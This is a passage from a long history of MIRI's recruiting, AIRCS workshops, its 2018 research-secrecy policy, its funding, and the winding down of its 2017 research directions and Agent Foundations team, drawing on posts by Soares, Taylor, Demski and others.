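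Arthur was a rejected candidate giving his own account, but he also appreciated the workshop, thought the staff cared about the participants, and accepted that he had misunderstood some of what people told him. Another commenter thought that most people enjoyed such events and managed to ignore their effect on job prospects, but that the same awkwardness was common at gatherings in this community. Kmett, who had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops, said he went partly to learn how to talk about AI safety to computer scientists without giving them a wrong impression of MIRI. Even if Arthur misremembered some details, MIRI was judging people in a setting designed to make them speak freely, and anyone who badly wanted the job had a reason to be guarded.

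### Retraining and internships

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 for the AI Safety Retraining Program. The program was meant to pay a few technically skilled people to study for three to six months so that they could move into full-time work on alignment. Shlegeris chose the recipients without formal applications. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported two grants totaling $54,000. One went to Carroll Wainwright, who became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on the responsible use of AI.

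The programme's recipients studied machine learning, which did not directly support MIRI's own projects. MIRI was writing Haskell and looking for alternatives to gradient descent. The programme made more sense as a service to the rest of the field, because engineers who learned machine learning could apply to places such as OpenAI's safety team.

Internships were a more direct route to a job at MIRI. In 2018 the institute took nine research interns for an average of two and a half months each. They cost about $170,000 in total, or roughly $7,500 per intern per month. MIRI had raised its pay because the engineers it wanted as interns had other offers. Four people who attended AIRCS that year took internships. By spring 2019 MIRI was interested in hiring three of the nine interns and had made formal offers to two.

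### How many people MIRI hired

Hiring was slow at first. By late November 2018, a year into the two-year plan, MIRI (2018) reported two new research staff. It had about ten promising candidates from AIRCS and still considered ten hires achievable, though ambitious. By May 2019 the total was three: Kmett, James Payor and Ben Weinstein-Raun, an engineer from the self-driving car company Cruise who had come through AIRCS. MIRI now thought it would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end of the year.

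The result was slightly better than that. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) reported eight new research staff, with a ninth due in February 2020. That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. The newest recruits included Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at Google and contributed to OpenAI's program that plays the video game Dota 2, and Rafe Kennedy, who had worked at a data science company and then done independent research. The ninth was Seraphina Nix, who was finishing a degree in mathematics. Evan Hubinger, a former intern, joined to continue his own theoretical research on alignment.

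MIRI came within one or two of its target, but with fewer engineers than it had wanted. In November 2018 Shlegeris had written that MIRI would hire dozens if it could, but would probably hire about ten in the following year. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked a year later what had happened, Shlegeris, speaking for himself, said MIRI had hired about five and that he had been wrong by a factor of two.

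He gave two explanations. MIRI increasingly offered internships or trials before permanent jobs, so people he had met and liked one year might not join until the next. This fits the hiring dates, as five of the eight hires came after May 2019. He had also come to think that MIRI needed to be choosier about technical skill, because relatively small differences in competence seemed to make large differences in output. The work involved a lot of abstract computer science, and MIRI's code relied on advanced Haskell techniques that helped programmers who understood them and hindered the rest. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on and understand how it fitted with everything else. He had therefore become more selective about whether people would do well working with so little direction.

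In 2017 MIRI expected engineers to be easier to find because it no longer needed only people who could work independently. Two years later its recruiter, Shlegeris, was again selecting for independence, which weakened part of the original case for hiring engineers. He thought that with more managers MIRI might be able to hire engineers who were excellent in other ways. So the shortage of engineers was partly a shortage of managers, which MIRI was better able to fix than a shortage of talent.

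He advised people who wanted to improve their chances to learn Haskell and some dependent type theory. He said it might even be worth taking a Haskell job, since they might become good enough for MIRI to want them, though he felt awkward recommending a plan aimed at a single employer. MIRI also hired people who knew no Haskell.

By December 2019 MIRI was drawing most of its hires and job trials from AIRCS. The 16 AIRCS workshops of 2018 and 2019 would have had about 240 places at 15 people each. Even if all nine recruits had come from these workshops, MIRI would have hired fewer than one participant in 25, compared with about one in six from its 2013 workshops. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2013 figure includes people who joined years later, and AIRCS was also meant to supply other organisations. But Shlegeris had picked participants he thought were probably good enough technically,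 so most of the later selection must have depended on other things, including whether they wanted the job.

### What the new posts cost

MIRI's spending grew much faster than it had planned:

| Year | Forecast, December 2017 | Forecast, November 2018 | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.5 million | just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | $4.8 million | about $6 million |

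MIRI had spent $2.1 million in 2017 and expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020. The original plan implied an extra $1.6 million a year by 2019 for ten new people, or $160,000 each. MIRI was actually spending about $3.9 million a year more than in 2017 and had eight new people, or nearly $490,000 each.

Only part of that went to the recruits. MIRI had also hired more operations staff and raised the salaries of existing staff, some of whom had asked for low pay to keep its costs down. In 2018 it spent about $300,000 on securing and fitting out a larger office. Workshops and internships added to the total, though MIRI did not publish a separate cost for AIRCS. Total spending per researcher may be a fairer measure. It was somewhat over $200,000 in 2017. The 2020 budget comes to $340,000 for each of the 20 researchers, or closer to $300,000 if MIRI kept hiring during the year as it planned.

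Much of the increase was deliberate. MIRI had received far more from donors in 2017 than it expected, and decided that broader recruiting and competitive pay were good ways to use the money. The higher pay probably helped it hire people like Kmett and Schlatter, who could have earned a great deal elsewhere. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12 per cent less than the year before but well above what it spent.

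It is harder to say whether the engineers sped up the research as MIRI had hoped. In its review of 2018, MIRI called its progress steady but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. At the end of 2019, Soares again reported slower progress than he had expected. He felt a little less confused each week, but he had hoped for exciting results and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own thinking. This suggests that progress was still limited by how quickly a few senior people could work out their ideas, and extra programmers could do little about that. A year later, he wrote that the programme had largely failed.

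In December 2019, MIRI was still optimistic that more staff would mean faster progress. It planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020 and expected to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. The last workshops took place in early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

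## Recruiting for research that outsiders could not see

In November 2018, just as it began trying to hire faster, MIRI announced that its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares explained that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless someone made "an explicit decision to release those results", usually because MIRI expected the release to bring a specific benefit to safety. MIRI still described its aims in general terms, and Garrabrant and Demski had recently published an introduction to the problems of Agent Foundations.

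Axios covered the decision in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), which quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. He thought it useful that an AI research organisation had taken this step, if only because others could learn from the consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

### Why MIRI closed its research

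Soares's first argument was that MIRI would reach important insights sooner if its researchers spent less time explaining their results and defending their intuitions to a wide audience. Papers had been slow to write, and the one on the Löbian obstacle alone had taken two months. But people also learn from writing things up, and Soares said in the same post that writing *Logical Induction* had made the researchers less confused. MIRI expected the policy to speed up its research significantly on balance. Its reports of disappointing progress in 2018 and 2019 show no sign of a speedup, although nobody knows how the same work would have gone in public.

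He also thought that half-formed ideas were little use to others. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes because he could not express his intuitions formally. James Clerk Maxwell later put them into three lines of mathematics. Soares placed MIRI's work at Faraday's stage, at best. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood its reasons for doing the research, and he concluded that they got little from the papers. He preferred to wait until MIRI had something closer to Maxwell's equations.

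The comparison weakens his argument, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, someone in his own laboratory would have had to do Maxwell's work. MIRI was counting on finding its Maxwell among its own staff while making it harder for such a person to discover that the work was interesting. The argument is also a better reason for MIRI not to polish its ideas than to hide them, since posting rough notes takes little effort, as its December 2013 workshop had shown.

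The third reason does bear on rough notes. Soares worried that insights about alignment could help other people build more powerful AI, and he gave two examples to show why this was hard to predict. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 comes out as between 2 and 3. This protects against rounding errors but does not speed up any calculation. If MIRI's insights were like this, he thought it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, cannot sort photographs of cats on its own, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning that can. A theory of how to direct an optimiser might similarly help people build stronger ones years later. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of insight it had, so he favoured caution and potentially very long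 delays.

According to Salamon, MIRI tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, and two years later machine-learning researchers still had no use for the theory. But one harmless result is only weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Conjecture, another alignment organisation, shared the worry and later adopted an internal secrecy policy, reasoning that alignment research can lead to insights about making AI more capable.

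How much this reason matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. Soares accepted that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's ideas would probably have no time to influence how others built it. Many at MIRI thought it at least plausible that deep learning was that close, but they disagreed among themselves, and he sensibly would not commit the institute to a policy that was safe only if AI came soon. However, his argument for haste is strongest if AI is close, while his concern about helping other developers is strongest if it is not.

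Soares also argued that secrecy would help researchers explore ideas. He wrote that he and his colleagues shied away from ideas when they had not yet worked out how those ideas might affect AI capabilities. They had therefore tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", and researchers reported that they could brainstorm more freely. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Soares added that people concentrate better when they are not imagining how their work will look to others. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *On MIRI's new research directions*, who had recently been thinking about the value of focus, found this convincing.

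This is the best supported of the four reasons, because MIRI had tried the arrangement before adopting it. But the evidence consisted of the participants' own impressions, and it supports a milder policy than the one MIRI chose. Researchers who want to speak freely need to know that nothing will get out without a decision. MIRI could have given them that assurance and still reviewed every result after, say, six months. Instead, a result stayed private unless somebody made a case for releasing it, and MIRI had just told its researchers that explaining their work was a secondary priority.

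### What candidates and researchers lost

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. It would do less to speed up other people's work and get less feedback on its own. Donors would have less to go on when deciding whether to support it, and keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden. Soares was not very worried about the loss to other researchers, and recruiting was the only problem he said MIRI would work hard to offset. He expected MIRI to bear the other three in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, when it needed outreach and money more.

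Candidates could no longer read the work before deciding whether to do it. Soares advised that people who disliked logical induction would probably dislike the new research too, but this gave applicants only an indirect test. In the same post, he mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which MIRI had been showing to mathematicians since 2013. He wrote that the paper would be out "soon", then corrected this to "eventually". Anyone who had become interested in MIRI because of that problem now had to take his word that he had solved it.

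Soares wrote that sharing less research meant fewer chances to try out collaborations and notice which ones worked well for both sides. MIRI had seen Eisenstat refute Garrabrant's conjecture at a workshop, but an outsider could not refute a conjecture in the 2017 research directions without knowing what it was. MIRI could still test programmers with quizzes and paid tasks, but to see them do the research it had to take them on as interns or for a trial, which may be partly why it increasingly used internships and trials in 2019. Both cost far more time and money per person than inviting someone to a workshop.

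For researchers, much of the disadvantage of secrecy came when they left MIRI. Taylor, who left in 2017, could show a later employer *Logical Induction* and other papers. An engineer who spent the next three years on the unpublished work would have had mostly references from colleagues, who could not describe it in detail either. The risk was greatest for people early in their careers and smaller for Kmett, who already had public software libraries.

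Even some of the people MIRI paid could not see this research. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate who works on a mathematical theory of learning for alignment, has said that MIRI pays its associates but does not employ them, and that Kosoy was "not privy to its internal operation or secrets".

### What MIRI offered instead

Soares told applicants that he, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and several other safety researchers believed the work had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival. He said they would have serious and considerate colleagues, work on problems close to fundamental questions about intelligence, and write no grant proposals. MIRI also said it would fund, or help find funding for, any deep and truly new idea in alignment, even one unrelated to its own agenda.

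Applicants could also talk to the people doing the research, and the AIRCS workshops gave them several days to do so. In November 2019, Shlegeris took questions from Effective Altruism Forum readers in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* ("ask me anything"). He said he would give his own views and generally would not clear his answers with anyone else at MIRI.

Applicants had to trust MIRI's judgement about work they could not see. Soares recognised that many people found MIRI's outlook "weird/silly/wrong" at first, and that some came round to it after months or years. He suggested that readers who expected to come round, and for good reasons, start getting used to it early by reading Yudkowsky and attending the workshops. This was practical advice, but it also meant that the most likely applicants were people who already trusted Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI had just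 relaxed its demand for a very close match in research taste, and the secrecy probably brought some of that selection back.

MIRI did make exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined in 2019 on terms that kept his research public by default, so outsiders could still read and criticise his work and he could keep building a public record. MIRI could easily agree to this because he was continuing his own theoretical research and it had already seen his work as an intern. It could hardly have given the same terms to someone it hired to write Haskell for the secret projects.

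### Jessica Taylor's account

The most detailed public description of secrecy inside MIRI is by Taylor, who left more than a year before MIRI announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021), Taylor wrote that the institute became very secretive in 2017, after its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many researchers were working on secret projects, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them.

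Taylor recalled a rule that researchers should not ask one another what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project might then have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to tell an executive about their projects, and the executive would put people with similar ones in touch. Taylor also remembered people at MIRI discouraging a blog post on when human-level AI would arrive, because they thought discussing this openly could make such AI arrive sooner.

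Soares remembered the origin of the secrecy differently. He wrote that various researchers had wanted to do closed research and had then discussed at length how much a project could keep private, including its results, its direction and even the names of the people on it. He had once tried to get a group of them back to research by telling them to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor replied that the rule had come from above at a meeting, that she had objected to it, and that MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

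They agree that some projects were closed, and that MIRI at least considered keeping secret who worked on them. If Taylor is right about the rule, it weakened the best argument for the later policy, which was that closed research let people talk freely among themselves. Researchers who cannot ask what their colleagues are doing lose much of that freedom.

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether such rules could ever make sense. One thought that people who understood the alignment problem should be able to talk to one another without an authority's permission. Others pointed out that military and intelligence organisations tell even trusted staff only what they need to know, because trustworthy people also make mistakes. Another argued that an organisation has to set its rules in advance, because it may be too late once it knows it has a dangerous secret. These are fair arguments for some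 secrecy. But MIRI had a few dozen people at most and was trying to connect abstract ideas, so it had more to lose than a large agency from keeping its researchers' work separate.

In December 2021 Taylor published a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (an infohazard is information that does harm when it spreads). She wrote that secrecy seemed to take priority over a decent pace of research. She also argued that MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors because of extraordinary claims about what it could achieve. By her account, it withheld the information they could have used to check those claims, on the grounds that it was dangerous, and also withheld whatever they would have needed to judge the danger. Taylor called this "a black hole at the center of the organization".

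One of Taylor's examples shows how hard it was to tell a throwaway remark from a hint at an institute where people routinely held back ideas they thought dangerous. She recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed for human-level AI were probably already public, and that she could work out for herself how to put them together. Soares said they had been arguing about how far off such AI was, and that he had remarked in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the literature. Taylor then added a note that he had not meant to call this likely.

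In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a LessWrong comment thread used to test a new voting system, Soares replied to the second post. He said that many of Taylor's claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and that the two of them had struggled to understand each other since the end of her time at MIRI. Taylor acknowledged that nobody's memory of events so long ago was perfect. Her account is therefore better evidence of how the secrecy affected her than of the exact rules.

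In the same thread, Taylor wrote that MIRI had published much less good work since 2017, and that she did not believe the private research was as good as the earlier public research. She had also acknowledged that disillusionment might be leading her to exaggerate the change. Because the newer research was private, MIRI could not settle the matter by pointing to it. Any candidate who heard the criticism had to decide whether to believe a former researcher or the people who were hiring.

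### Large grants for unseen work

Soares had expected the policy to make fundraising harder, but MIRI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, gave more money. It had found the research difficult to judge even when MIRI published it, and could not expect the new programme to produce many reassuring papers like *Logical Induction*.

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had changed how it decided the size of its grants to several large organisations in the effective altruism community. According to MIRI (2019), a small committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations replaced a single programme officer, and Open Philanthropy averaged the members' judgements. MIRI reported a first-round grant of $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the amount as $2,652,500. MIRI later put the second half at about $1.06 million,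 which fits the lower figure, so the difference may have been a later addition. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another funder of work on catastrophic risks, gave MIRI $600,000 at about the same time.

A year later, MIRI (2020) announced a grant of $7,703,750 over two years, its largest yet. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of its expected spending in 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million was due to Open Philanthropy's new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership.

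The new grant was about three times as large per year as the one from 2017. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before, and that the committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The members may well have known things about MIRI that the public did not. Backing people the funder knows is a reasonable way to fund work that cannot be published, but nobody outside the committee could check its reasoning. The programme's later failure doesn't show that the grant was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails.

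### Objections from smaller donors

Most donors had no such committee to rely on. When MIRI held a public fundraiser in December 2025, its first in six years, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over the previous several years. The reader thought that withholding work might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. The reader added that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could say what kind of project each one was, how many hours it had taken and whether it was still going.

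Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the reader was making too much of the secrecy. He said MIRI kept its research private because it feared speeding up AI, but it did not publish complete lists of outputs and budgets because it wanted to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one exhaustively. He said donors who wanted to pay for a specific, known product "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI".

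The reader then asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what the record showed about the team's ability to do future work. Other charities whose projects kept changing still answered such questions. Sabien, speaking personally, counted the Agent Foundations team and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book as clear successes, and the failed research push as a good bet. Sabien said MIRI seemed fairly good at estimating its chances but could not offer comparisons to help outsiders judge its future projects, because it meant to try things it had never done before.

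Donors would need to see the estimates to judge them. Publishing forecasts and scores for the closed programme, as Soares had done for the earlier research, would have helped them do so without revealing any results.

According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. The total of $3.4 million was 57 per cent of the $6 million goal. Secrecy alone does not explain the shortfall. MIRI was now raising money mainly for policy and communication work, which is public, and it did not know how many of its old donors would support that work. Cryptocurrency prices had also fallen, and people who had made money from cryptocurrency had been important donors.

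Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. Together, the gifts were nearly four times as large as the total from the fundraiser. This fits the reader's view that MIRI's approach was better suited to large private donors than to the public.

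## Ending the research programmes from 2020 to 2024

In December 2019 MIRI expected to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. A year later it told its supporters that the research these hires were to join had made little progress and that its leaders were looking for a better plan.

### The announcement of December 2020

Because of the pandemic, MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley in March 2020, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in small groups in the countryside. They liked it enough that MIRI considered leaving Berkeley permanently. MIRI (2020) reported that they got feedback on their ideas sooner and changed course more often. The biggest change was the move away from the 2017 research directions.

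Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the private work he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". By this he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts on it. He reported no experiment or theorem that ruled the approach out.

Soares, who knew the results, named three possible causes of the programme's failure but did not know which was responsible. MIRI might have carried out the idea badly, the problem might be very hard, or the theory behind the work might be wrong. Better managers or different recruits could have fixed bad execution. There is some evidence of bad execution, since Shlegeris had said a year earlier that MIRI had too few managers to use engineers who needed direction. If the theory was wrong, recruits could have saved the programme only by noticing the mistake sooner. Outsiders cannot tell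 which explanation is right because the results stayed private.

Part of the trouble was that the research was slow. Soares wrote that somebody would eventually build AI that could match people at most tasks, and that alignment research had to be ready by then. A slow project was therefore worth abandoning even if it might succeed. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory.

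MIRI did not simply dismiss the team. Some staff left for other work because MIRI was turning away from the research that had particularly suited them. This probably applied most to the functional programmers, since few other alignment projects needed advanced Haskell. Some stayed to try to rescue the 2017 research directions, for example by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. Others moved on to different experiments. MIRI gave no names or numbers, and it acknowledged that trying to rescue the old directions took time away from finding something better.

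MIRI was considering whether to house a variety of approaches whose researchers could learn from one another, commit to one new approach after a period of exploration, or carry ideas from the 2017 work into something else. Its leaders' disappointment with their own research had not made them more hopeful about anyone else's, and they did not expect their next project to resemble what was popular elsewhere. This made recruiting hard, because MIRI had no settled plan to hire people for and did not want them to bring plans from other groups.

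In the 2025 fundraiser discussion, Sabien was more generous than Soares had been. He called "the research push of 2020/2021" "absolutely the right bet", though he said it had produced essentially nothing. He described it as an ambitious project for many people, built on a speculative idea that had a chance of being amazing. The dates he gave match the last year of the 2017 directions and the attempts to rescue them.

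The lack of results does not refute him, since a sensible gamble can still lose. But his verdict depends on how the odds looked when MIRI made the bet, and on whether it could have seen any flaws in the theory earlier. Sabien concluded that projects had a chance only when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owned them, and that small, clear projects worked out more often than large, vague ones. By the first test the 2017 directions should have done well, since Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had each brought an idea to them, but they did badly by the second.

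### The research that continued

MIRI's other research continued, most of it also in private. MIRI named two public pieces as its most interesting of 2020, both in the older, mathematical tradition.

Garrabrant developed the theory of Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent starts with an agent separate from its environment and a fixed channel between them for actions and observations. Garrabrant instead used a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the rest of the world could do, and each cell is the world that results. Several tables can describe the same world. If two people are moving a piano, the pair can be a single agent in one table, with their joint choices as its rows. In another, the first person is the agent and the second person's choices are among the columns. Comparing the tables gives a mathematical way to say that one agent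 is part of another.

The other piece was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who had been an intern in 2018. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner has a list of complete descriptions of the world and shifts probability between them as evidence arrives. If the truth is not on the list, the theory guarantees very little, and no agent can hold a complete description of a world that contains the agent. Kosoy and Appel allow incomplete hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second card in a deck is red, with no assumption about the others. The agent then chooses the option with the best worst-case result among the worlds that fit the hypothesis, so it can exploit the pattern it knows without guessing the rest.

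Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI had hired on terms that kept his work public, spent much of the year comparing eleven proposals for building safe AI with methods similar to those then in use. He also began mentoring two newcomers to the field. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most such proposals, so they were evidently willing to employ someone whose research they would not have chosen.

### A smaller budget and a narrower search

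MIRI had forecast spending of $6.8 million for 2020. By its later accounts it spent $7.7 million, and in the December announcement it attributed most of the excess to moving staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. According to MIRI (2025), its team and spending both peaked in 2020. By 2022, after MIRI had scaled back, spending had fallen 30 per cent to $5.4 million, still about two and a half times the 2017 figure.

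A lack of donations did not force the cut. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 and cancelled its usual winter fundraiser, partly because it wanted firmer plans before asking for money. It had been short of money in 2014 and of researchers by 2016, but now it was short of ideas it believed in.

In an online discussion in 2022, a MIRI employee said that Yudkowsky and Soares were discouraged. They thought their past research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves or to make the institute's focus. Some of MIRI's earlier programmes were still running. As the employee understood it, the leaders thought these were producing some results, but too slowly to matter before powerful AI arrived.

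The employee still considered direct work on alignment the most useful thing anyone could do, and wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches so that others could move to whichever one worked. The employee complained that nearly everybody in the field relied on optimistic assumptions, for instance that a system's good behaviour would carry over to higher levels of intelligence as reliably as its abilities did. MIRI preferred an approach that was unlikely to succeed but would really help if it did.

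MIRI was looking for two kinds of people. The first, and by far the more important, was people who could come up with promising new ideas about alignment. MIRI wanted them to start by posting their ideas on LessWrong. It would think it "crazy to not fund anyone" whose ideas had "a shred of hope", either by hiring them or by introducing them to other funders.

MIRI also wanted executives who could run a large alignment project mostly without supervision. Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas that seemed worth pursuing, but nobody to lead them. A candidate had to see what was promising in one of these ideas after little contact with him, then develop it without constant correction. The employee compared this to finding good company founders, but harder, because the founder had to be devoted to someone else's idea. The best way to be hired was to do well in the Visible Thoughts Project, in which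 MIRI paid people to write interactive stories annotated with the thinking behind each step, to be used for training language models. The employee suggested that people who fitted neither description, engineers in particular, apply to Redwood Research, another alignment organisation.

MIRI no longer had work that a good programmer could speed up, which had been its reason for recruiting engineers. It now needed people who could supply the ideas themselves, much like Soares's ideal researcher of 2016.

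The search was also much more passive. In 2013 MIRI had flown people to Berkeley, taught them the problems and watched them work. Now candidates had to learn the subject and publish something good before MIRI took an interest. This took little effort from MIRI and let others criticise the ideas as well. But it suited people who already wrote on LessWrong, and MIRI still decided which ideas had any hope and thought very few did. The employee conceded that people of the first kind seemed to be rare.

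MIRI did take on one small team. Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, recalled starting in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. Around January the team added James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen, who came from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Jeremy Gillen joined a little later. Soares had hired Hebbar, who then did some of the hiring.

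Soares mentored the team loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa found this "a pretty strange format". Soares later recalled going through a list of his own flaws with Hebbar on hiring him. He had no such habit with the people Hebbar took on. Hiring through Hebbar let MIRI add researchers without adding much to Soares's load, but most of them joined without the warnings he would have given them. He was also drafting a handbook that winter for people who dealt with him, and he thought the team had made little use of it. Kwa went part time in March 2023 and left that September.

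### The end of the Agent Foundations team

Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues stayed at MIRI for three and a half years after the 2017 directions ended. Their position weakened as MIRI turned to policy and public communication. When it announced new leaders in October 2023, MIRI (2023) wrote that it still supported several technical research programmes but that research was "no longer our top priority".

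In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they became steadily more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time. MIRI called the team's research "stellar".

Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar objection in 2016, though they had also doubted that MIRI was studying the right problems.

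MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or becoming its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations for a project, does its accounts and lends it legal status, while the project raises its own money and makes its own decisions. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Sponsorship would have let donors give money for the team alone, at little expense to MIRI beyond some administrative work. MIRI wrote that parting ways "made the most sense" and did not explain why.

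MIRI probably could have afforded to keep the team. That December, MIRI (2024) reported reserves of just over two years' spending, which was slightly above its minimum target and more than it had usually held when it ran fundraisers. The decision seems to have been based mostly on what MIRI's leaders believed in.

The researchers were looking for work at an awkward time. The same newsletter reported that OpenAI had broken up its Superalignment team after both its leaders resigned. The team had set out to solve the alignment problem in four years. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, had attended MIRI's 2013 Oxford workshop as a student.

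In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured any funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on grant applications and job hunting. The closure was therefore reducing the team's research well before June.

Demski had opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay a creator monthly. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he would have preferred having many small patrons to regularly justifying himself to grant-makers. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to earn a salary. Several told him to add much more expensive levels, since supporters could not choose a level he didn't offer. Somebody soon signed up for $500 a month.

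People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, so he went back to tiling agents. Besides the old question of when an AI can trust its successors, he was asking when people are justified in trusting an AI. He saw the two questions as closely related because both involve relying on a mind without being able to predict its actions in detail.

Soares had expected private research to go faster. Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and his impression was that this slowed it down significantly. People at MIRI had assumed that if they found something good enough, "something would happen", but he had never been clear what. He came away feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work, though he still thought some work should be secret, chiefly work that could make AI dangerously capable. One former employee's impression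 cannot settle whether secrecy slowed MIRI down, but it is some evidence, because Demski had worked under the policy for as long as it existed and had done public work alongside the private kind.

### Whether MIRI should have kept the team

By mid-2024 MIRI was asking governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. A reader of the newsletter on LessWrong found it odd that MIRI was dropping its Agent Foundations team at the same time. The reader argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time, so MIRI should want at least to sponsor research on the problems it thinks people have to solve. The reader also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would earn a living.

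Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI's main aims were now to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation. It would also consider promising alignment projects, whether useful with or without a pause, if they suited MIRI or seemed unlikely to happen elsewhere. The team arguably met the last condition, since no other organisation was waiting to take it in. Another reader asked what sort of research would qualify, and whether MIRI meant work worth anyone's time or was setting itself a higher bar.

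The disagreement is partly about who should do the research during a pause. In early 2024, MIRI (2024) had said that Soares and Yudkowsky did not think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to make human minds more capable first, and to leave alignment to those smarter successors. On that view, another ten years of theorems from the present generation matter much less. The LessWrong reader had anticipated this argument and replied that the successors would surely want to start from as much earlier work as possible.

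Another critic wrote that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights, so a one-year delay achieves nothing if nobody is doing useful research. MIRI wants an indefinite halt, and with unlimited time it matters little whether the research starts now or in a decade, but the critic saw no clear way to get such a halt.

MIRI's hiring record supports the critic's argument if the halt is short. Demski and Herreshoff each joined the staff four years or more after their first workshop. If researchers of this kind take that long to recruit, a pause of a few years could be mostly over before a new team was ready, and the easiest way to have one ready is to keep the old one. This doesn't show that the team was working on the right problems, which MIRI's leaders had come to doubt.

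A commenter on the January strategy predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". It is hard to tell whether MIRI dissuaded many people. Far more places did alignment research in 2024 than in 2013, but very few of them did MIRI's kind of theory.

Others thought the team might be better off elsewhere. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research might be critical and should be ready for a time when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, the supporter decided that an institution devoted to Agent Foundations, with its own fundraising, agenda and budget, would be healthier than being crammed into an organisation that had lost hope in the work. Another reader added that MIRI could then be as controversial as it liked, and that the researchers might get funding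 from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

These are good reasons for independence, but they hold only if somebody funds it. Fiscal sponsorship by MIRI would have given the team most of the same freedom and an office to handle its money from the first day.

### AFFINE

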